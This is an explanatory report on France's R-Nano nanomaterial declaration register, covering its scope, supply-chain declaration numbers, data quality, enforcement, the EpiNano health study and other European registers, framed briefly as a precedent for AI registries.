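# France's R-Nano nanomaterial register as a precedent for AI registries

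## What must companies declare to R-Nano, and why did France require it?

R-Nano is France's online register of nanomaterials, substances made of or containing particles of about 1 to 100 nanometres (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre). Since January 2013, any company that makes, imports or distributes at least 100 grams of a nanomaterial in France in a year has had to declare it there the following spring. ANSES, the French agency for food, environmental and occupational health and safety, runs the register for the environment ministry. In 2025, 1,092 French companies and research bodies filed 9,051 declarations, according to the ministry's yearly report, *Éléments issus des déclarations des substances à l’état nanoparticulaire* (2026).

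R-Nano is relevant to registries of AI models, or of the computing power used to train them, because France had to settle questions that any such registry raises: what must be registered, what amount is too small to report, which firms in a supply chain must file, and how a buyer can describe something that only its supplier has measured.

### Small particles, unseen market

ANSES's *Nanomaterials* lists sunscreens, textiles, food and paints among the products that contain nanomaterials. Manufacturers use them for properties that come partly from particle size, and some of these result from the larger surface area of small particles. A sphere's surface area per unit of volume is six divided by its diameter, so a powder of 100-nanometre grains has a hundred times the surface area of the same weight of 10-micrometre grains. Very small particles can also cross biological barriers. ANSES's *Exploitation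 des données issues de la déclaration annuelle des substances* (2025) explains that the toxicity of a nanomaterial can therefore differ from that of the same substance in bulk, and that some nanomaterials have no bulk counterpart. ANSES adds that, in the common view, a nanomaterial is generally at least as toxic as the bulk substance.

The evidence of harm has become stronger for a few substances. In 2022 a European review of silver, including its nanoscale form, ended with its classification as a suspected reproductive hazard. European regulators also presume that long multi-walled carbon nanotubes cause cancer in people who inhale them. For other substances, ANSES still says that technical limits and missing data hamper risk assessment.

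The authorities also did not know who was handling which nanomaterials. REACH, the EU regulation on chemicals, requires registration only above one tonne a year, and it had no specific requirements for nanomaterials until 2020. The deputy Pierre Morel-A-L'Huissier raised the one-tonne exemption with the environment minister in the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 79817* and asked about adapting existing rules to nanotechnology. CAS numbers, the standard identifiers for chemicals, do not record size, so one number can cover several different nanomaterials.

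In another exchange in the Assemblée nationale, a deputy reported that nanotechnology had reached children's products, cosmetics and food, that nobody could be sure products sold as "nano" really were, and that a consumer association wanted traceability for each product. The government replied by pointing to a yearly declaration of substances by those who make, import or distribute them. This was narrower than the association's request, and the register still tracks substances rather than individual products.

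### From the Grenelle to the decree

The declaration grew out of the Grenelle de l'environnement, a national consultation on environmental policy that ran from September to December 2007, as the minutes of an ANSES expert committee, *Procès-verbal du CES AP 2024-2028* (2025), recall. Parliament gave it legal force in the law of 12 July 2010, known as Grenelle II, with three aims:

- to know nanomaterials better, meaning their identity, the quantities in circulation and their uses;
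- to trace them from the manufacturer or importer down to the distributor who supplies the last professional user;
- to gather knowledge for risk assessment and for informing the public.

The government's explanatory memorandum put knowledge of the market first. It left industry to assess hazards, so a company can complete its declaration without showing that its product is safe. A separate provision, article L. 523-2 of the environment code, allows the administration to demand a fuller file on hazards and exposure. As of January 2026, the administration had never done so, according to the ministry's *Éléments issus des déclarations*.

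Two further texts implement the duty. The first, *Décret no 2012-232 du 17 février 2012* (2012), took effect on 1 January 2013 and contains the definition, the threshold and the deadline. The ministry's consultation draft, *Décret relatif à la déclaration annuelle des substances à l’état nanoparticulaire*, had proposed a threshold of 10 grams, but the ministry settled on 100. The second text, an order of 6 August 2012, lists what goes into a declaration.

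Companies address their declarations to the environment minister, whose risk-prevention department oversees the scheme and publishes the yearly report. In August 2011, departments of three ministries asked ANSES to work out which physical measurements identify a nanomaterial and to build the website. ANSES now runs the register, which involves opening accounts, answering declarants' questions, maintaining the software, passing data to a short list of public bodies and preparing the figures for the ministry. If a declaration is incomplete, ANSES asks the company to finish it within two months, but only the minister can impose a fine.

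### Which substances and which companies

Under French law, at least half of the particles, by number, in a "substance in the nanoparticulate state" must have one or more external dimensions between 1 and 100 nanometres. Particles stuck together in clumps count too.

Counting particles gives very different results from weighing them. Suppose that of every 100 roughly spherical particles in a powder, 60 measure 50 nanometres across and 40 measure 500. The powder is a nanomaterial because 60% of its particles are small enough, although they make up only about 0.15% of its mass (a particle ten times as wide weighs a thousand times as much). With 45 small particles and 55 large ones, the whole powder would fall outside the register. The decree lets ministers lower the 50% threshold in specific cases, for instance on health grounds, and ANSES recommended a lower threshold in 2020. When ANSES reviewed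 a year of declarations for its *Note d'appui scientifique et technique* (2026), it could not identify any company using a lower threshold.

In that note, ANSES examined how a new definition of nanomaterials would affect the register. France based its definition on a 2011 European Commission recommendation, which the Commission replaced in 2022 with a version ANSES considers more restrictive. ANSES applied the new wording to 10,097 declarations from 2022. About 90% would clearly stay and only three would almost certainly go. Most of the rest lacked the data to decide. Most of those, 790 declarations, concerned pigments in liquid mixtures, which ANSES thinks it realistic to keep. France has not adopted the new definition. The results suggest that doing so would remove little from the register, but ANSES could not identify substances that the new wording might add.

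Two other conditions narrow the scope. The manufacturer must have intentionally made the substance at the nanoscale. The 2011 European text also covered natural and accidental particles, so engine soot could fit the European definition but not the French one. A substance in a mixture must also be unbound, meaning that it could be released or extracted during normal or reasonably foreseeable use. Materials designed to release nanoparticles are also in scope.

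The duty falls on anyone who does one of three things in France with at least 100 grams of the substance in a year:

- **manufactures** it, even for the company's own use;
- **imports** it, from another EU country as much as from outside the EU;
- **distributes** it to professional users, whether for money or free of charge. Retailers can fall under this heading.

A company does not have to file a declaration if it only uses a nanomaterial in its work or if its goods only pass through France in transit. The rules also do not apply in New Caledonia, French Polynesia and a few other overseas territories.

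The 100-gram threshold applies to each substance separately, and a change in particle size or surface treatment makes a different substance. A laboratory supplier with ten nanomaterials at 90 grams each therefore has nothing to declare, while a wholesaler with a long catalogue may have to file many declarations. In 2025 the average French declarant filed 8.3 declarations and the busiest filed 133. Distributors outnumber importers and manufacturers. In 2022 wholesalers of grain, seed and animal feed filed the most declarations, with 3,305, ahead of chemical wholesalers with 2,062.

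### What goes into a declaration

Declarations are due before 1 May and cover the previous calendar year. The ministry moved the 2025 deadline to 31 May, mainly to help distributors at the end of the supply chain, who have to wait for information from their suppliers.

The ministry's draft of the 2012 order, *Arrêté relatif au contenu et aux conditions de présentation de la déclaration*, divides the form into five parts. The first identifies the declarant and its sector. The second, on the substance, is by far the most demanding. It covers the chemical name, formula and CAS number, impurities, average particle size, a curve of the size distribution, the size of any clumps, shape, surface area per gram, crystal structure, coating and surface charge. The company must also name the method it used for most of the physical measurements. A few requirements are less strict, such as surface charge,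 which companies must report only "if this information is available".

The remaining parts cover the quantity in kilograms, the intended uses and the professional customers. Companies choose the uses from REACH's code lists for sector, product type, industrial process, article type and route of release into the environment. They must give customers' names, addresses and countries, as Kiefer and Franco (2017) note in *Declaring customers*, their practical guide to the form.

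The declaration rules are lighter for research. A company that uses a nanomaterial only for scientific research, and puts nothing on the market, may declare just its identity and sector. Public research bodies may file one simplified declaration for all their research; the register received 70 of these in 2025. Under the defence derogation, a company still has to declare, but it can ask the defence minister to keep its information from the public, which nobody did in 2025. A request fails if the minister does not answer within three months.

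### The declaration number

R-Nano lets distributors reuse their suppliers' data, because few own an electron microscope and they have no practical way to measure the surface charge of every powder they resell. Each declaration receives a unique number, which the declarant must pass on to the distributors and professional users it supplies. When one of these customers files its own declaration, it can enter that number instead of completing the entire second part of the form, and the software copies in the supplier's data on the substance. The customer sees only the chemical name, so the supplier can give the state a full description without revealing trade secrets to its buyers.

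Using the number is optional because a supplier can send its customer the data instead, but only 8% of declarations in 2025 did not use it. ANSES can partly reconstruct supply chains by following numbers from one declaration to the next. Most 2025 declarations were between one and seven links down a chain, and five was the most common position.

French law cannot oblige foreign suppliers to declare, but they can do so voluntarily. Companies in the European Economic Area can file themselves, and those outside it can file through a European representative. The filing has no legal force and serves only to produce a number that the French importer can use. About a hundred foreign firms filed in 2025. The importer has to deal with any gaps in a supplier's filing, because it can no longer excuse missing data on certain physical measurements by saying that the supplier didn't provide it.

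Under this arrangement, each company also depends on its supplier. A distributor may sell this year what it bought two years ago from a supplier that has since stopped handling the substance. In May 2022, ANSES asked suppliers to give such customers an updated declaration number on request, even if the suppliers had nothing of their own to declare, according to *France Asks Providers to Give Updated R-Nano Declaration Numbers to Customers* (National Law Review, 2022).

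### Following 500 kilograms of pigment

In a hypothetical case, a French importer buys 500 kg of a nanoscale pigment from a German manufacturer and sells all of it to a distributor, which sells it to a paint maker. The paint maker mixes the pigment into liquid paint. It sells paint containing 300 kg of the pigment to painting contractors in France, paint containing 120 kg to households through its own shop, and paint containing 80 kg to a buyer in Belgium.

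| Company | What it files | Number it enters | Number it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| German manufacturer | Voluntarily: identity and measurements of the pigment | None | A |
| Importer | 500 kg imported; uses; the distributor as customer | A | B |
| Distributor | 500 kg distributed; uses; the paint maker as customer | B | C |
| Paint maker | 300 kg distributed; uses; the contractors as customers | C | D |
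| Painting contractors | Nothing | None | None |

The paint maker must file because it uses the pigment and then distributes it, unbound, in a mixture. It should enter the weight of the pigment, not the paint. This evidently confuses people, since ANSES asked for clearer guidance on it in 2025. The three French declarations add up to 1,300 kg for a single 500 kg lot. To avoid such double counting, national totals include only what companies produce or import.

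The contractors are the last professional users, and tracking ends with them. They receive number D but need it only if they resell the paint.

The reporting chain ends sooner for the other 200 kg. The decree defines a distributor as someone who supplies professional users, and a professional user as someone established in France. Households are not professional users and the Belgian buyer is not established in France, so on the wording of the text neither sale counts as distribution. The 80 kg sold to the Belgian buyer still count toward the French total, because the importer declared them on arrival and nobody subtracts them when they leave.

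If the paint maker had sold to a furniture factory instead, the factory would have been the last company to appear in the register. Once the paint has dried on a chair and the pigment is fixed in place, the chair is a finished product outside the scheme, so nobody has to declare it when it is sold, used or thrown away. In 2020, ANSES recommended extending the register to finished products. It repeated that advice in 2025 and recommended including waste as well.

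## Did companies comply, and how good was the data?

Companies filed 3,409 declarations in 2013, the register's first year. The number peaked at 14,583 in 2015, fell to around 10,000 in 2017 and was 9,799 in 2025. These counts include declarations from foreign suppliers (748 in 2025). The series below comes from the ministry's *Éléments issus des déclarations des substances à l'état nanoparticulaire*.

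| Year filed | Declarations | French declarants | Tonnes made or imported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 3,409 | 670 | 494,462 |
| 2014 | 10,417 | 1,490 | 397,131 |
| 2015 | 14,583 | 1,518 | 415,774 |
| 2016 | 14,016 | 1,516 | 475,766 |
| 2017 | 10,308 | 1,391 | 424,323 |
| 2018 | 10,478 | 1,288 | 387,886 |
| 2019 | 10,122 | 1,216 | 399,717 |
| 2020 | 10,871 | 1,195 | 346,168 |
| 2021 | 10,589 | 1,203 | 286,559 |
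| 2022 | 10,714 | 1,175 | 302,347 |
| 2023 | 9,839 | 1,094 | 305,443 |
| 2024 | 8,585 | 1,096 | 299,956 |
| 2025 | 9,799 | 1,092 | 339,905 |

The number of declarants in 2013 is uncertain. In May 2014 the ministry told parliament that more than 930 declarants had filed by the end of June 2013, but its later tables list only 670 French entities and 59 foreign ones for that year. Both sources give the same number of declarations and roughly the same tonnage.

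### Why the counts do not measure compliance

Between 2013 and 2014 the number of declarations tripled while the tonnage fell by a fifth. This can happen because a handful of large producers and importers determine the tonnage. In the 2025 figures, five substances made up 99% of the mass produced in France, and two of them, silica and carbon black, accounted for all of that year's rise in production. The total excludes distributors' declarations, so hundreds of distributors could stop filing without changing it.

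The number of French declarants is a better guide, and it fell by 28% between 2015 and 2025. The register does not show why. Some companies may have stopped handling nanomaterials, merged with others, or decided that their products fell outside the definition, while others may simply have stopped filing.

Calculating a compliance rate requires knowing how many companies ought to file, and neither the ministry nor ANSES appears to have published an estimate. If 1,200 companies were required to file in 2025, 91% complied, but if 3,000 were, only 36% did.

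ANSES ran into a version of this problem in its February 2026 study of the new European definition. It could not identify substances that the definition might add, because its only measurements of nanomaterials on the French market were those in R-Nano. A search of scientific papers and patents could show what kinds of nanomaterial exist, but not whether anyone makes, imports or sells them in France. In 2025 ANSES's expert committee still listed complete coverage as one of two priorities for the register.

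A few figures give partial evidence about compliance. At the 2025 deadline, 392 declarations were still unsubmitted drafts, so their owners at least knew about the register. Some companies declare when they don't have to, and 2.2% of the declarations from manufacturers and importers that year were for less than 100 grams. Simplified declarations from public research bodies fell from 101 to 70 in one year, possibly because of growing neglect or because some bodies combined their filings.

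The dip in declarations in 2024 is also hard to interpret. About as many French companies filed as in 2023, but they filed 1,343 fewer declarations, and the total recovered most of that drop in 2025. Late filing may explain part of the dip, since the yearly report leaves out anything submitted after the deadline.

### What was in the declarations

These counts include every company that submitted the form, however little it filled in. Incomplete declarations were a problem from the beginning. In *Question écrite n° 48935*, the deputy Marietta Karamanli pointed out to the environment minister in 2014 that 41% of the first year's 2,776 usable declarations did not identify the substance chemically. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *1er recensement des nanoparticules* also reported that identifying substances had been the main difficulty in analysing that year's data.

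The ministry replied that many newer nanomaterials had no CAS number, but it conceded that companies had also left out numbers they were required to give. It had identified a further 179 substances from their names. Reporting of CAS numbers has since improved a great deal, and 96% of French declarations included one in 2025.

The physical measurements were worse. ANSES decided on its own initiative to evaluate the register after its sixth year, 2018, according to ANSES committee minutes (2025), and published the results in late 2020. The evaluation covered some 52,000 declarations from 2013 to 2017, nearly everything filed in those years, so sampling error is not an issue. ANSES examined how much data companies had supplied, its quality and relevance, and what public health bodies had been able to do with it.

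ANSES found that 90% of the characterisation data was unusable. This data included particle size, specific surface area (the surface area of a gram of powder) and surface charge. Only 10% of the declarations gave correct information on use. ANSES concluded that the register had only partly achieved its aim of tracing nanomaterials.

The main cause was that the online form required less than the law did. The 2012 order made most of the measurements compulsory, but the form let companies answer "information unavailable" in the section on the substance and "not applicable" in the section on its uses. The authorities allowed these answers to help companies through the first years, then kept allowing them. Exemptions removed more information, and there was no system for verifying entries. A company could therefore submit on time without ever having measured its powder, with little risk of being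 questioned.

### How one blank field spreads

Most companies enter a supplier's declaration number instead of describing the substance themselves. In 2025, about 8,300 of the 9,051 French declarations relied on data another company had entered.

Suppose a register holds 100 declarations, ten of them from companies that measured their own materials. Nine of these companies each have four customers further down the supply chain that import their data. The tenth is a large pigment maker whose number passes through importers and wholesalers to 54 others.

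| Who leaves surface charge blank | Declarations with the blank |
|---|---|
| One of the nine smaller suppliers | 5 of 100 |
| All nine smaller suppliers | 45 of 100 |
| The pigment maker alone | 55 of 100 |

In the last case, 90% of the companies that measure did their job properly, yet most of the register is defective. So a high share of bad declarations, such as the 90% that ANSES found in 2020, doesn't imply that a high share of companies were careless. The authorities could also repair a lot of the data by getting a few companies to correct their entries, if they knew which ones.

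A wrong number is worse than a blank because it is harder to notice. A distributor sees only the chemical name, so it cannot tell that its supplier typed 500 nanometres instead of 50.

The ministry's report acknowledges that poor data can spread in this way and names foreign suppliers as one source. These suppliers do not have to complete every field, even though many French declarations may depend on theirs. Supply chains have also become longer. Most declarations clustered around the third link before 2025 and around the fifth in 2025. Some companies at the far end of the chain have written to the register's helpdesk to complain that suppliers pass on information late or not at all.

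### The 2022 form

After the 2020 evaluation, ANSES and the ministry tightened the form. Since 1 January 2022, French manufacturers and importers have been unable to answer "information unavailable" for certain measurements. The new form also has an updated list of measurement methods, and most of the menus for describing uses no longer include "not applicable". The stricter measurement rules apply at the top of the French supply chain, which makes sense because the data spreads down from there.

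The February 2026 ANSES study is the best available test of the result because it used declarations filed in 2022, the first year of the new form. Specific surface area was missing from 2,722 of the 10,097 declarations, or 27%. About another quarter gave values so implausible that ANSES questioned the sincerity of the data, so only around half of the declarations had a credible figure.

This is not quite a fair test of the 2022 changes. According to ANSES, companies could leave the surface-area field empty until 2024, when the software began to require an answer. (The ministry's report contradicts this, saying that nothing in the system has changed since 2022.) The result also concerns only one property, so it cannot be compared with the 90% from the earlier evaluation to show progress. It does show that a basic measurement was still missing or doubtful in half of the declarations after the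 first reform. Companies had filed four rounds of declarations on the new form when the ministry wrote, in January 2026, that it would take several years of declarations to judge the effect on quality.

ANSES notes in a footnote that making a field compulsory ensures that it is filled in, but not that the company answers sincerely. Some false entries should still be easy to catch, because the measurements constrain each other. For separate, smooth spheres 50 nanometres across, made of a material that weighs 4 grams per cubic centimetre, the surface area should be about 30 square metres per gram. Real particles are rougher and clump together, so a company might reasonably report 20 or 60, but not 3,000. In 2025 ANSES recommended software that would flag suspected typing errors of this kind.

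The change to the section on uses seems to have achieved little. Companies use one menu to select the type of article the substance will end up in, such as a vehicle, a textile or a battery, and they can no longer choose "not applicable". In 2025 they chose "other" in 86% of cases and then had to explain the choice in a free-text box, where some typed "not applicable" by hand. The ministry published the explanations exactly as typed, and they include "Non applicable", "N/a", "Not applicable", "Non apllicable", "Xxxxx", a full stop and "4675", which is the activity code for chemical wholesalers.

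Many of them were probably right to do so. Plant protection products accounted for 52% of the product categories declared that year, and a pesticide sprayed on a field does not become part of any article. One company wrote that its raw material was not an article. When the ministry removed "not applicable", it removed an option that some companies had used correctly and others out of laziness, and the register now mixes both kinds of answer in a column of free text. "Other" had been one of the two most common answers in this menu every year since 2017.

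Companies gave better answers when the question concerned something they knew. They chose "Other" in only 8% of answers on the type of chemical product and 10% on the sector of use, but in 37% on how the substance reaches the environment. The ministry suggests that the categories for this last question are very technical, and that some describe stages in a product's life that the declarant never sees. Unclear wording caused trouble even on simple questions. ANSES found that companies often seemed unsure whether to enter the code for their own business or for the one that would use the substance.

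### Judging a new definition with incomplete data

The gaps make it harder to answer practical questions with the register. When ANSES estimated how many declarations would still fall under the new European definition, it found that 9,062 (90%) clearly would, accounting for 97% of the tonnage. Another 926 lacked the data needed to decide, and 106 might no longer fall under it, depending on how companies interpreted vague terms in the new text.

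ANSES first removed the substance types that the new definition explicitly excludes. It then applied the definition's surface-area test, which excludes any material with less than 6 square metres of surface per cubic centimetre, the value for solid spheres one micrometre across. R-Nano records surface area per gram, so ANSES had to find each substance's density elsewhere and multiply by it. Where the surface area was missing, it tried to use a value from another declaration of the same substance. Finally, it checked whether the particles were solid and whether a company might argue that they were single molecules, which the new definition also excludes.

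ANSES treats all clays, silicates, metals and carbon materials as solid, so those not excluded by the surface-area test stayed in automatically. A carbon black with no surface area on file could therefore count among the 9,062. The 90% is a reasonable estimate of the effect of the new definition, but it is little evidence of the quality of the declarations, since many passed because of their chemical family.

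The declarations themselves could not settle the 790 pigment cases among the 926, so ANSES assumed that pigments are always solid. This assumption relies on outside knowledge but is good enough for this purpose. The other 136 cases remained undecided, including 75 simplified declarations from research.

ANSES's experts had sounded more positive in June 2025. They concluded that the information the scheme requires makes it possible to characterise substances in fine detail, but that information on uses, sites and exposure remains patchy. They also said that checks on the data and companies' growing experience had made the register more reliable. The two assessments are compatible because the experts were describing what the form requires, whereas the 2026 study examined what companies had entered in 2022. Declarations filed since 2024, when surface area became compulsory, may be better. Repeating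 the 2020 evaluation on those years would show whether they are.

### Fines and inspections

The penalties are small. Article L. 523-4 of the environment code, reproduced in OPPBTP's *Article L523-4 du Code de l'environnement* (2023), allows the administration to fine a company up to €3,000 and charge it €300 a day from when it receives the decision until it complies. A company that held out for six months would owe about €54,000 in daily penalties, so these are a more serious threat than the fine. The administration must impose the fine within a year of establishing the breach.

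Neither the ministry nor ANSES seems to publish how many inspections take place or how many companies have paid penalties. Without those numbers, it is impossible to say whether the penalties deter anyone. Regional environment and labour inspectors carry out the checks. In 2025, ANSES recommended giving them more support, partly so that they could clear up doubtful entries quickly.

One published case gives an idea of what a check involves. In June 2024 and again on 3 June 2025, inspectors visited a Toyo Ink Europe Specialty Chemicals plant at Oissel, near Rouen, that makes high-performance pigments, notably for screens. DREAL Normandie's *Rapport de l'Inspection des installations classées* (2025) lists the accuracy of the company's R-Nano declaration as one of four points examined. The inspectors asked the company for supporting evidence by 18 August 2024 after the first visit, and closed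 the point without further action after the second. Their findings are in a confidential part of the report, so the public cannot learn whether the original declaration contained errors.

The company did receive a formal notice in August 2024, but it was for breaching REACH. It had to revise its safety reports on two nanoscale substances and had done so by the inspectors' second visit. Their remaining demands concerned dust from a vacuum cleaner and the possible release of a pigment into the Seine.

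The same inspection included an independent measurement, which R-Nano declarations rarely seem to undergo. The plant makes another nanoscale substance by treating a supplier's product with water, and the company had to show that the supplier's data also fitted its own material. A laboratory found that the size below which 90% of the particles fell was between 30 and 35 nanometres, compared with the supplier's figure of 65 to 75. DREAL Normandie judged the difference insignificant and accepted that the two substances were similar.

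## What was the data used for, and why did the EU not copy the register?

The public can see only a small part of R-Nano. Within six months of each year's deadline, the environment ministry must publish the chemical names and uses of the substances that companies declared. According to *Éléments issus des déclarations des substances à l’état nanoparticulaire*, quantities, trade names, customers and almost everything else about a substance's identity are confidential by default. Companies can request confidentiality for further details if publication would harm a trade secret or the intellectual property in their research. The ministry also publishes national totals and some quantities as ranges. A reader can therefore learn that companies in France handle nanoscale silica, and roughly how much, but not which factories use it or how small the particles are.

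A second decree of February 2012 lists the bodies that may request extracts from the register: the medicines agency, the public health agency Santé publique France, two institutes for workplace and industrial safety, the High Council for Public Health, the bodies that monitor poisonings, and regional waste observatories. They have made a little over 28 requests since 2013, or about two a year. The number of requests is a weak measure of the register's value, because one extract can support years of research and the count excludes ANSES, which uses the data in its own risk assessments.

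The French state has never used its power to demand toxicity and exposure data, so researchers can use R-Nano to find nanomaterials but have to look elsewhere for evidence of harm.

Some of the requests were for studies of construction workers' exposure to titanium dioxide, a white pigment. Researchers can follow the customers named in declarations from a pigment importer to a paint maker and then to the building firms that buy the paint. Tracking ends there, so the register doesn't show how many people those firms employ, how often the workers spray or sand, or whether they wear masks. Researchers have to get this information from the employers.

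### EpiNano

EpiNano, a programme to monitor the health of people who work with nanomaterials, was the most ambitious project to use R-Nano, and it ran into this problem. The health and labour ministries asked for it in 2007, and recruitment began in 2014. Santé publique France's *Dispositif national EpiNano* (2025) explains why the agency ended it.

The plan was to find sites that made or used titanium dioxide, silica, carbon black or carbon nanotubes, and to work out which jobs there exposed people to them. Employers would then supply the workers' names so that the agency could look up their illnesses and deaths in national health records and compare the rates with those of unexposed people.

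R-Nano was the only national source that could have made the first step possible. From an extract of 24,687 entries covering 2019, the agency identified 432 sites that might qualify. The register could not show which jobs involved exposure or who did them, so the later steps depended on employers, who were free to refuse.

Most eligible sites refused to take part in the agency's pilot survey in 2021 and 2022. The agency drew 50 sites at random from the 432, replacing some that were unsuitable, but nine of the 50 turned out to be ineligible. Of the other 41, 25 refused, five could not be reached or stopped replying, three agreed but sent no data, and eight (20%) took part. The most common reasons for refusing were a lack of time or interest and a policy of not answering surveys. About a quarter of the refusing sites said the subject caused anxiety or that they feared their workers' reaction.

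The confidentiality rules made recruitment harder. The agency had hired the polling company Ipsos to contact the sites, but the ministry let it receive only their names and contact details. Ipsos did not learn which substance a site handled or who had filed its declaration, although R-Nano holds both. It took 732 calls, about 15 per site, to find the right person to talk to. Medical inspectors from the labour ministry also promoted EpiNano, but only four sites joined through them. The inspectors do not have access to R-Nano, so they could not easily tell which local companies to approach. In 2018, the High Council for Public Health had recommended giving them extracts from the register.

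Better access would have saved time but probably would not have rescued the programme, because 61% of eligible sites in the pilot refused outright.

Across its second phase and the pilot, EpiNano enrolled 26 sites and 630 workers. Santé publique France calculated how many exposed men it would need for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the risk of various diseases:

| Disease | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
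|---|---|---|---|
| Acute coronary syndromes, such as heart attacks | 760 | 318 | 118 |
| Lung cancer | 2,734 | 980 | 302 |
| Bladder cancer | 13,702 | 4,823 | 1,298 |
| Parkinson's disease | 14,414 | 14,166 | 13,068 |

EpiNano's 529 men would be enough to detect a doubling of heart attacks after ten years if all of them had the same level of exposure to the same substance, but the 26 sites listed 128 nanoscale substances between them. The agency estimated that approaching every remaining eligible site would bring the total to between 1,150 and 2,300 workers, which it judged too few to detect an excess of disease in the short or medium term.

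Santé publique France said it stopped because employers had no obligation or incentive to take part, collecting the data took too much work, and R-Nano was incomplete and hard to access. It suggested requiring companies to declare their exposed workers by name, possibly through R-Nano.

### What ANSES would change

ANSES also wanted the register to be more useful for protecting health. For its June 2025 opinion, ANSES asked a group of experts what public bodies could do with the declarations, and the group interviewed bodies that used the data or might use it. It proposed three main products:

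- summary sheets for each substance, sector or region;
- indicators of sudden changes in quantities, declarations or customer numbers, which could reveal either a new market or a mistake;
- estimates of how many workers and nearby residents might be exposed.

The exposure estimates show why the register would have to change. Suppose a company has its head office in Paris and handles carbon black at plants in Lyon and Lille. If it files one declaration from Paris, nobody can use that entry to count the people living near the carbon black. ANSES therefore wants a separate declaration for each site, giving the quantities there, the number of workers concerned, and the amounts released in waste, effluent and smoke. Companies would also have to give each customer's official identification number, to make it easier to link declarations along a supply chain.

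ANSES proposed extending the register to finished products, ending the exemptions, and giving occupational health services and research bodies access. Its experts also suggested a searchable online database for the public, with protection for confidential data.

These changes would have solved only part of EpiNano's problem. A count of workers at each site would have shown Santé publique France where to look and how large a study it could hope for. The agency would still have needed employers to hand over names, which is why it asked for more than ANSES did.

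ANSES acknowledges that it did not consult the declaring companies about its proposals, and says that consultation will be necessary. This is a significant gap because the experts rated each product by its usefulness to public health bodies and by how much the register would have to change, but not by its cost to companies. They also recommended simplifying declarations, which is hard to reconcile with more declarations and more compulsory fields.

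### What companies said about the cost

The European Commission had looked at those costs a decade earlier, when it was considering an EU register. It hired two consultancies, RPA and BiPRO, to evaluate R-Nano's first year. Their *Study to Assess the Impact of Possible Legislation to Increase Transparency* (Camboni, Bowman and colleagues, 2014) drew on a survey of companies, a meeting with industry in Paris, and questions to the French authorities. The consultants found that most of the work was measuring and describing substances. Companies also spent considerable time interpreting the law and its definition of a nanomaterial, although the consultants expected this to take much less time as companies gained experience.

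The companies' main criticism was that the register had made suppliers and customers wary. Some said many of their trading partners now asked for "no nano" products to avoid the paperwork. If this was common, the register was shrinking the market it was meant to describe, whether or not the products were dangerous. The evidence is weak, however, because it consists of companies' own accounts after one year.

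Camboni and colleagues also describe a Danish estimate of the work involved. Before Denmark set up its register, its environmental protection agency looked at 369 companies that made or imported building materials. It expected 5% to 10% of them to have products containing nanomaterials. Each of these would need about 100 hours to start reporting and 20 hours a year afterwards. The others would need about ten hours each to establish that they had nothing to report. If 7.5% of the companies had such products, those with nothing to report would account for about 55% of the initial hours, which a count of time spent on declarations would leave out.

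The Danish agency also examined ways to reduce the reporting burden. Its fullest form had 39 items. A minimal version would have cut the work by 60% to 80% but would have been less suitable for assessing risks to health or the environment. Exempting carbon black and some titanium dioxide would have saved makers and importers of paint, varnish and coatings up to 80% of the work, but it would have left the authorities without satisfactory information on two of the most widely used nanomaterials. Denmark exempted both substances, according to *A European nano-registry as a reliable database for quantitative risk assessment* (Pavlicek, Part and colleagues, 2021).

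French industry made a similar case for a narrower register. Companies considered it unnecessary to declare materials they had sold safely for decades. About 80% of the substances declared in the first year had been on the market before 1981. Camboni and colleagues could not establish whether these had been sold in nanoscale form that early, although industry said the most common ones had been on sale for many years.

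Long use is not strong evidence of safety if nobody has followed the people exposed. Santé publique France says studies of workers have not established that any of EpiNano's four groups of substances causes disease. But those studies classified exposure by chemical without accounting for particle size, so they could easily have missed an effect specific to small particles.

Consumer and environmental groups, by contrast, welcomed the register as a first step but thought it published too little. They also noted that nanosilver and carbon nanotubes were missing from it, as Santé publique France still did in 2025. This is a serious gap, because silver and long carbon nanotubes are among the few nanomaterials for which the evidence of harm has become stronger. Publishing more of the register would not fill the gap, because the missing materials may be fixed inside finished products, fall below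 the 100-gram threshold, or be handled by companies that do not file. Extending the register to finished products would address only the first of these possibilities. The groups' case for more openness is stronger for information the state already has, though publishing customers' names and quantities would also reveal them to competitors.

### Voluntary schemes, other registers and REACH

Britain and the United States tried voluntary reporting before France made it compulsory. Voluntary reporting places no burden on unwilling companies, but it also lets them withhold their information. Camboni and colleagues cite an earlier review for the Commission, which concluded that voluntary schemes in several countries had failed to attract enough companies or gather enough information. EpiNano's low participation rate also suggests that voluntary schemes struggle to attract companies, although EpiNano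 asked far more of employers than a yearly form would.

Four other European countries adopted compulsory reporting after France. Pavlicek and colleagues compared their rules using legal texts and interviews with the authorities. The table also includes REACH for comparison.

| System | What it covers | Yearly minimum | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, 2013 | Nanomaterials, alone or in mixtures | 100 g | Finished products |
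| Denmark, 2014 | Consumer mixtures and articles | None | Carbon black, titanium dioxide, pigments, products under sector-specific laws |
| Norway, 2015 | Hazardous chemicals, with a box to tick for nanomaterials | 100 kg | Chemicals not classed as hazardous |
| Belgium, 2016 | Nanomaterials and, since 2017, mixtures | 100 g | Pigments in mixtures, products under sector-specific laws |
| Sweden, 2018 | Chemical products, with details of any nanomaterials | 100 kg | Pigments, metal powders, companies with turnover under 5 million kronor |
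| REACH, nano rules since 2020 | Chemicals, including nanoscale forms | 1 tonne per company | Smaller quantities |

Belgium's register is the most similar to R-Nano, and it also gives each entry a number for suppliers to pass on. However, Belgian companies must register a nanomaterial before they put it on the market, whereas French companies declare it the following year. The French authorities can therefore use the declarations to describe the market, but not to learn of a new material before it goes on sale.

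The Belgian register is also much smaller. In 2016, about 100 companies made 475 registrations, while R-Nano received 14,016 declarations. The difference is not a sign of poor compliance, because Belgium has a smaller economy, its register did not yet cover mixtures, and it exempts many products that France covers.

Norway and Sweden added questions about nanomaterials to their existing registers of chemical products. Companies therefore don't have to report to a separate system, but the registers' 100-kilogram minimum excludes materials they handle in small amounts, such as those still in development.

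French industry questioned whether R-Nano added anything to REACH, and the two do overlap a good deal. More than 60% of the substances reported to R-Nano in its first year had an ordinary, larger-particle form with a full REACH registration. Since 2020, REACH has required companies to give the size, shape and surface properties of the nanoscale forms they register, either one by one or in sets of similar forms. REACH also has rules for assessing the safety of these forms.

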